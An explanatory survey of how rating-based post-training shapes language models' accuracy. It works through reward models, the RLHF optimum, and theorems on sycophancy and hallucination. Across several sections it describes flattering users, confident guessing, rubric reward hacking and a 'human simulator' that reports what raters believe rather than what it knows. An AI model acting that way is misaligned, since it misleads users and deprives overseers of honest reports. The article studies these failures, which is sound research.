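# How reward training shapes accuracy and coherence in language models

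## How models are trained on ratings, and what it means to represent truth

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text and writes by picking one token after another. Developers make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude from language models in two phases. They first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text, then train it to produce answers that score well. The score often represents approval, either given by human raters or predicted by a second model. People tend to like answers that are accurate, well written and interesting, so this training might be expected to produce all three qualities. There is a large and rather untidy body of research on how far it does so.

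OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes what happened when staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong, and it also got Kalai's birthday wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, in which three chatbots were asked about the dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the year 2002. The title is plausible for Kalai's field, but both it and the year are wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations.

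### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the word that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. OpenAI points out that nobody labels this text true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent writing. This matters more for some errors than for others. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no pattern, so unless the training text mentions a particular one often enough, the model has little to go on beyond the format of a date.

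Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then produces text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

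Training after pretraining is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its recipe is still the standard way to explain post-training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate these answers, using some 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict text, as in pretraining, but the text now comes from the contractors' examples.

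Judging answers is quicker than writing good ones, so in the next stage the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs in which one answer is preferred to the other. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high, though it means they disagreed on more than a quarter of the judgments.

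OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to take in a prompt and an answer and to put out a single number, the reward r. The link between this number and the rankings is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is modeled as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change these probabilities, because the differences would stay the same. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

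The formula doesn't include the reason A won. A may have been correct, or merely polite and neatly laid out, and the fitted number can be the same. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model combines into one number. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that because the reward model learns from human approval rather than an independent measure of quality, training can favour answers that merely look good to raters.

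In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective in its usual form. Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

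where the starting model is normally the one that came out of SFT. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved. For any one answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one; then average this over the answers that the trained model produces. An answer that has become twice as probable contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The constant β sets the price of moving.

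The penalty keeps the language model close to the starting model because the reward model learned from a certain kind of answer, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. The penalty also stops the language model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. It does not favour truth, because it holds the model near its starting habits whether or not those were accurate. The objective's exact solution only reweights the starting model's answers according to their reward.

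### Where the score comes from now

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that β times the log-ratio of new to old probability can serve as the reward. Substituting this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula lets one train the language model directly on preference pairs, so training still depends on somebody's preferences.

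Developers now often use a language model instead of a person as the rater, and sometimes they use no rater at all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data behind OLMo 3, an openly documented model. In 125,000 of the pairs, the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters is always labeled as preferred and the answer from a model with 0.6 billion as rejected, so the label records only which model wrote which answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

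*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the now common version of training with verifiable rewards, which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. For example, a program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or tests whether a text obeys a stated constraint. This method rewards correctness, but only on tasks that a program can check.

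Current systems mix these signals. Lambert, in the November 2026 edition of the textbook, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and verifiable rewards, with RLHF as just one part. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V4 models with rule-based checks and test cases on tasks that were easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which gives only a score, with a language model that evaluated answers using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Rubrics make the standard explicit, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they are still proxies, because training pushes the model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may not match the quality its writers intended.

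Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. How much ratings shape a given model's behaviour depends on the kind of task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, says preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly", and observes that developers often skip it entirely for reasoning and agent work.

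### Truth, calibration and the other properties

A statement is true if the world is as the statement describes it. Ouyang and colleagues distinguished truthfulness in this sense from honesty, which depends on whether a model's statement matches its own "belief". They measured only truthfulness because they considered the model a black box whose beliefs nobody could infer. Much later research has tried to examine the internal workings of models.

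Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The confidence may be the probability that the model assigns to its answer or the certainty that its wording conveys, and these can differ. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

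| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is 0.12. Most of it comes from the top row, which has 15 false answers given with high confidence.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model has learned much. The model in the table got 61 of 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 61%, its calibration error would have been zero, but those scores wouldn't have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model assigns equal probability to every possible text. It has zero error by their measure of miscalibration, even though it has learned nothing about the language.

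Well-formed text follows the rules of its language or format, whatever its content. Kalai and colleagues' sample errors include "Greatings. How kan eye help?" and a wrong birthday for a person named Colin Merivale. Their theory counts both as errors, which simplifies the mathematics, but only the greeting is ill-formed. The birthday sentence is grammatical but false, and training affects these two kinds of error very differently.

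Coherence can mean that each part of a text follows from the last, or that a model's answers are logically consistent with one another. If a model says in one answer that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and in another that the Rhine is longer than the Danube, it is incoherent in the second sense, however well it writes. Neither kind of coherence guarantees truth, since a conspiracy theory can be both well told and free of contradiction.

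Finally, interestingness is the degree to which people find a text, problem or idea worth their attention, and only their judgment can measure it. It is the quality closest to what ratings capture. Lambert asks students to choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, as an example of a comparison with no right answer. But a rater may pick a poem for its rhymes, length or cheerfulness, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

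No stage of rating-based training directly scores any of these properties. Pretraining scores the prediction of the next word, and SFT scores imitation. Reward model training scores agreement with the raters' choices, and the final stage uses the reward model's output as the score. In the InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether an answer contained a hallucination, but the reward model was trained only on their rankings. Those rankings could still reflect truth, because OpenAI instructed the contractors to consider it. But OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it only in the final evaluations.

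Training on ratings can indirectly make a model more truthful, but it can also fail to. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text (21% against 41%). In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained small open models from the Pythia family on general preference data. The largest model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, fell from 37.9% to 24.2%, though most of that loss had already occurred in the fine-tuning stage.

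### Decodable, used, rewarded

Claims that a model "knows" or "represents" the truth tend to conflate three questions: whether one can decode truth from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text), whether the model's answers depend on truth, and whether training rewarded it.

Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities. A researcher records its activations on sentences such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and fits a simple classifier, or probe, that separates the true sentences from the false ones with 95% accuracy. Whether a sentence is true can therefore be decoded from the activations. Yet when a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney", because its answers depend on how often a city's name appears near the country's name in the training text, not on the information the probe detects.

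If altering the activations that the probe relies on does flip the model's answers, then the answers depend on truth, or at least on something that tracks it closely. That wouldn't show that training rewarded truth. The raters may have cared only about friendliness, and the dependence may come from pretraining, since true sentences about capitals far outnumber false ones in ordinary text. Conversely, a developer might reward correct capitals with an automatic check, and the model might pass it by memorising a list of some two hundred countries and their capitals. Training would then have rewarded truth, but a probe for truth in general might find nothing.

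Real models can also represent information that their answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six open base models with their post-trained versions. When the task was to judge the truth of statements containing a negation, probes read the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, as if the information were absent, and their post-trained versions did much better. When the task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI, probes again separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, and post-training made the answers worse on average.

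In the two models that Laubrock could follow stage by stage, that decline came during supervised fine-tuning, before the preference stage began, so ratings did not cause it. In a separate training experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages they were reversed.

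## What theory predicts a model trained on ratings will do

The RLHF objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. It has an exact solution that we can write down without training a model. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution is useful because any fault in it comes from the ratings or the starting model, not from poor training.

### The starting model, reweighted

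Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. The model that maximises the objective gives y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To derive this, rearrange the formula as r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put the right-hand side into the objective in place of the reward. For any candidate model π, the objective becomes

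β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The candidate affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

In an invented example, the starting model words its answer confidently 30% of the time and hedges the rest of the time, and the confident answer's reward is one point higher. The formula multiplies the odds of a confident answer, initially 3 to 7, by exp(1/β).

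| β | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead means that raters choose the confident answer in 73% of comparisons, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the starting odds by exactly the raters' odds. At β = 0.5 it multiplies them by the square of the raters' odds, and at β = 0.1 by the tenth power. So a fairly mild preference, which more than a quarter of the raters' choices went against, can become something the model does almost every time. (The same arithmetic predicts that answers will become less varied.)

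Whether an answer is true affects the formula's result only through the reward, so every number in the table would be the same if the confident answer were false. The formula also assigns zero probability to any answer the starting model never gives, however high its reward, and it keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards.

### When training increases sycophancy

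Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to work out when training will increase it. They consider prompts that convey a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X is wrong. Let A be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. Their first theorem says that training changes the rate of agreement by

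Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

with the covariance calculated over the starting model's answers. (Their paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) Agreement rises if and only if agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential weights. Because A has only two values, the expression simplifies to

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the rate of agreement before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If we relabel the confident answer in the example above as the agreeing one, then at β = 0.5 the change is 0.21 × 6.39 / 2.92, or 0.46. That takes agreement from 30% to 76%, as in the table.

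When β is large, training moves the model only a little, and agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few answers with the highest rewards, so agreement can move in the opposite direction from what the averages predict. Suppose the model agrees in 30% of its answers before training and gives corrections in the rest. Every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 10%, which are exceptionally charming, get 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3. At β = 5, training reduces agreement to about 28%. At β = 0.5, it raises agreement to about 71%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are the charming ones.

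Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user. They conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from this effect. That seems right only for light training, because with a one-point lead and β = 0.1, the formula raises agreement from 1% to 99.6%.

Their next theorems relate the reward to the raters' preferences. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits those preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer are positive. The average is taken over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. It can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because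 the agreeing answer there is absurd, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and light training would reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters lean towards agreement because agreeing answers may feel more supportive, or because raters may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though they don't test this.

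All of this assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that reaches the exact optimum. When the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit the raters, the prediction holds only if the bias also exceeds a margin that depends on how bad the fit is. Shapira and colleagues therefore checked the prediction on real reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

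The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement from rising, a penalty on agreeing answers. In the two-answer example, the penalty would be one point. But the penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief, so whoever trains the model needs to know which beliefs are false.

### Why predicting text produces falsehoods

Training reweights the starting model's answers, so it matters how many of those answers were false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text will produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026, the version of their hallucination paper published in *Nature*).

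They do this by comparing the task of writing statements with the seemingly easier task of judging them. Collect all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count that as a judgment of "valid"; otherwise count it as "error". The theorem states

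rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration: it is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it judges valid and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the model classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but the true date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. δ is zero because the model classifies nothing as valid. By the theorem, the model will write a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.725%. The actual figure is 364/365,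 or 99.726%.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. If a false text is above it, the model writes that text with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice the text's weight in the test. If a true text is below the threshold, the argument depends on calibration. The training distribution puts some probability on true texts that the model has failed to recognise, and a calibrated model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. True texts account for little of the model's probability there, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest goes to false texts.

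A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. It assigns probability 1 to a response that may be rare in the training text, so δ can be close to 1, and the bound then doesn't imply any errors. Pretraining doesn't lead to a model like that. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining tends to make improvements of this kind. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a table of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of human text.

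### Facts seen once

The test is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already used an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often models will get such facts wrong. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the proportion of items seen exactly once so far. If a model trains on 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them concern a person mentioned nowhere else, then roughly 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people missing from its training data. A calibrated model that must name a birthday for one of these people will almost always be wrong.

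The later paper extends this to models that answer prompts and can abstain. With N training examples, of which a fraction s are the only mention of their fact, the rate of hallucination is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is a good approximation only for large samples. With a million examples and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%, and with 100 million it is about 18%. They also prove that some calibrated model does almost no worse than s, so the bound can't be improved much.

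The theorem assumes that answers to different questions are independent and that each fact can be stated in only one way. *Innovation* (2026) builds on Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework and notes two of its limits. The framework has no prompts, and under it a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, which would include many true statements. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in controlled experiments. They could not turn the bound into a reliable formula for predicting hallucination rates, because the coefficients varied with the model's type and size and with the data. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless read that work as largely supporting the relationship.

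Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Publications usually appear in many places, such as journal sites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few should occur only once in the training data. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound gives only a minimum rate of hallucination, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. This is plausible, but it means the count of facts seen once doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

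### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

These theorems don't rule out removing the errors in post-training. Santosh Vempala said in a talk on Kalai and colleagues' paper that one could in principle reduce them to zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers haven't done so because of how they grade models.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading. In the tenth, WildBench, admitting ignorance could earn some credit but might still score below an answer containing hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that guessing beats abstaining on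 a multiple-choice test even for a model that knows nothing, but on an open question only if the model has some idea of the answer.

The standard remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let c be the model's probability of being right, and let an error cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is some threshold between 0 and 1. Answering earns, on average,

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should abstain. At 80% it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

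Kalai and colleagues propose to state the penalty in the question itself, since the right threshold differs from one use to another and the model can't otherwise know it. They tried this on four leading models from late 2025, with 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without any stated penalty, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it also cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%. Once the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score, both with no penalty and with a penalty of one point. (With no penalty, the models used their two answers to choose the better one and did not abstain.)

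In the same experiment, when the questions set penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the safeguard had negative total scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models were told the rule but didn't follow it well, which suggests that they misjudged their chances of being right or had learned to answer regardless. Whether using such scores as training rewards would fix this is a separate question.

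### Objections to the grading explanation

Benchmark scores are not the reward used in training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the distinction matters less than one might think, because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by those scores. They don't measure how strong this influence is. A LessWrong post, *Paper close reading: why language models hallucinate*, which covers only the preprint's abstract and introduction, raises the question of why hallucinations have become rarer in leading models as benchmark scores have gone up, if developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both recognised that they didn't know Adam Kalai's birthday, while DeepSeek's chatbot made up dates until the prompt explicitly offered the option of not knowing.

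The *Nature* article accepts that hallucination rates have fallen substantially, and says that further progress may depend as much on measurement as on how developers build models. This claim is more modest than the preprint's, which described an "epidemic" of penalising uncertainty, and it seems easier to defend. Right-or-wrong grading discourages developers from reducing hallucination, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

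Wei Xing, an academic writing for The Conversation, objects that better benchmarks would leave commercial incentives unchanged, because users want confident answers and guessing takes less computing than working out how certain an answer is. If Xing is right about users, their ratings will also favour confidence. Under the reweighting formula, a model trained on those ratings will then answer more confidently, whatever the benchmarks reward.

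Another question in the LessWrong post is whether Kalai and colleagues distinguish gaps in the model's knowledge from gaps in the grader's. This distinction hardly matters for benchmarks because the grader has an answer key, but raters of ordinary conversations don't have one.

### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before any ratings, may also teach a model to guess. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote it up at length. In Goldberg's (2023) account, the problem arises because the people who write the example answers can't see which facts the model learned in pretraining. Suppose an example gives the birthplace of a minor poet. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, imitating the answer trains it to give facts it has learned. If it didn't, at best it memorises one more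 birthplace. At worst, it learns to name a birthplace whenever it is asked for one, whether or not it has any information.

Adding examples of "I don't know" doesn't solve this, because the writers have to guess which questions the model can't answer. A model may learn to decline all questions about minor poets, including the ones it could have answered. Training a model to copy another model's answers causes the same problem, since the two models can answer different questions correctly.

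Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty because it scores the model's own answers. Made-up birthplaces are mostly wrong and get low scores, so the model can learn to recognize when it has a basis for an answer. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error, which amounts to the threshold rule above. Goldberg also notes that if a model never says "I don't know", the trainer has no abstentions to reward. This follows from the exact solution, in which an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the model must first learn to abstain by imitating examples.

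Gekhman and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the part about imitation, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them and varied the proportion of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model was slow to learn the unknown facts, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other questions that it had previously been able to answer. Kalai and colleagues say that over time, hallucinations can fall at first and then rise. So the harm Schulman predicted does occur, but stopping training early avoids much of it. The Pythia results mentioned earlier also fit the argument, since most of the decline on TruthfulQA came during supervised fine-tuning, but that experiment didn't separate known facts from unknown ones.

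The case for reinforcement learning assumes that whoever gives the scores can tell a correct birthplace from an invented one. Schulman knew this assumption might fail. In the abstract of another 2023 talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman describes RLHF as a series of approximations and warns that each can take the result further from what the developers want.

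### What raters cannot see

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the extreme version of this failure. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system has detected the theft, but the people still see a diamond. They want to train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using the information it has.

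Suppose people train a system to answer questions about a vault they watch through a camera. They can reward it only for answers that seem right to them. Christiano and colleagues compare two ways the system could earn those rewards. A "direct translator" reports what the system knows about the vault, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Whenever the people's beliefs are correct, both give the same answers and get the same rewards, so under the exact solution, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

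When raters are wrong, the simulator, which says what raters believe, scores higher than the translator, which says what the model knows. If raters judge 1,000 answers and hold false beliefs in 50 of the cases, the simulator gets 1,000 approvals and the translator gets 950. More ratings of the same quality would only make the difference clearer. Training on questions that people can check thoroughly, in the hope that honesty carries over to the rest, doesn't solve the problem, because the simulator also answers those questions perfectly.

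This argument shows that the ratings don't determine which system one gets. Whether training will actually produce a simulator is an empirical question, and Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that it would. They were looking for a training method that would work even in the worst case. Direct translation might be easier to learn, since simulating a person's beliefs takes extra work, but a model trained on human writing has already had a lot of practice predicting what people believe. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to penalize simulation and found a possible counterexample to each.

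### Is a model trained for approval indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers think the training objective alone settles the question. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a chatbot's falsehoods. They prefer "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Soft bullshit requires only this lack of concern, while in hard bullshit the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what they are doing. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write convincing, human-like text rather than to convey the truth. On this view its true statements are also bullshit, since it produces them in the same way.

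The weak step is inferring how a model works from what it was trained to do. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein resist this kind of inference in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), where they defend the view that language models represent the world. A system trained to predict text may predict better if it represents the things the text is about. For instance, knowing physics helps in continuing a physics student's worked solution. Similarly, a model trained only to get high ratings can still benefit from representing what is true if its raters check what it writes.

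Whether a model gains by abstaining depends on how many of its errors the rater notices. In a simple scoring scheme, a confident answer earns 1 point, unless it is wrong and the rater notices, in which case it loses 3 points. Abstaining earns nothing. If the model has a probability c of being right and the rater notices a fraction q of errors, a confident answer earns 1 − 4q(1 − c) points on average. If the rater notices every error, the model should answer only when c is above 75%, which is the threshold rule again. If the rater notices half of them, the threshold falls to 50%. If the rater notices a quarter or fewer, the model never does better by abstaining, so it can ignore c.

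In this example, training for approval produces indifference to truth only if raters miss at least three quarters of the errors. If they catch more than a quarter, the highest-scoring model has to keep track of how likely it is to be right. We therefore can't infer that a model is indifferent to truth just because it was trained for approval, without also knowing how many errors the raters catch.

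Hicks and colleagues could answer that this is the wrong kind of concern for truth. A salesman who sticks to the facts only when the customer might check them is still a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. This is a fair point, and the example supports it, since the model is only as accurate as the rater's checking requires. But it changes the question to whether a model's answers still depend on the truth when nobody can check them, which is what *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* asked. Researchers can investigate that, and one group has built a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth.

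### What only experiments can settle

Every result above takes the reward as given. The reweighting formula gives the effect of a one-point preference for confidence, but researchers have to measure whether raters have that preference and how many errors they catch. The theorems also describe a perfectly trained model, without showing how close a real one comes.

Researchers also can't easily tell from released models alone which mechanism is at work. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes of hallucination without separating them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them by asking twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before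 collecting the data, that the rise would be greatest on questions where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it wasn't. Models that had only learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite sources, could have produced the same results. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require changing it during training.

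## What human raters and reward models reward

Before anyone trains a language model on the ratings, researchers can measure how strong raters' preferences are and how many errors raters notice. They do this by analysing raters' past choices or scoring answers that differ in only one way.

### Which answers raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

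Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though assertiveness was sometimes a better one. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. With everything else equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points, which multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 1.3 at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1. The estimate for truthfulness may be too low, because GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, and any random mistakes it made would weaken the measured link with raters' choices.

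In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They did this for three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors to a website that compares chatbots; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

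| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, close to what Sharma and colleagues' regression suggests. But much of this preference was for deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 for an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena these gaps were 14.2 and 23.4 points, and in Community Alignment they were 4.1 and −2.3. So whether raters reward undeserved agreement depends a lot on who they are and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding deserved agreement could still teach a model to associate agreement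 in general with reward.

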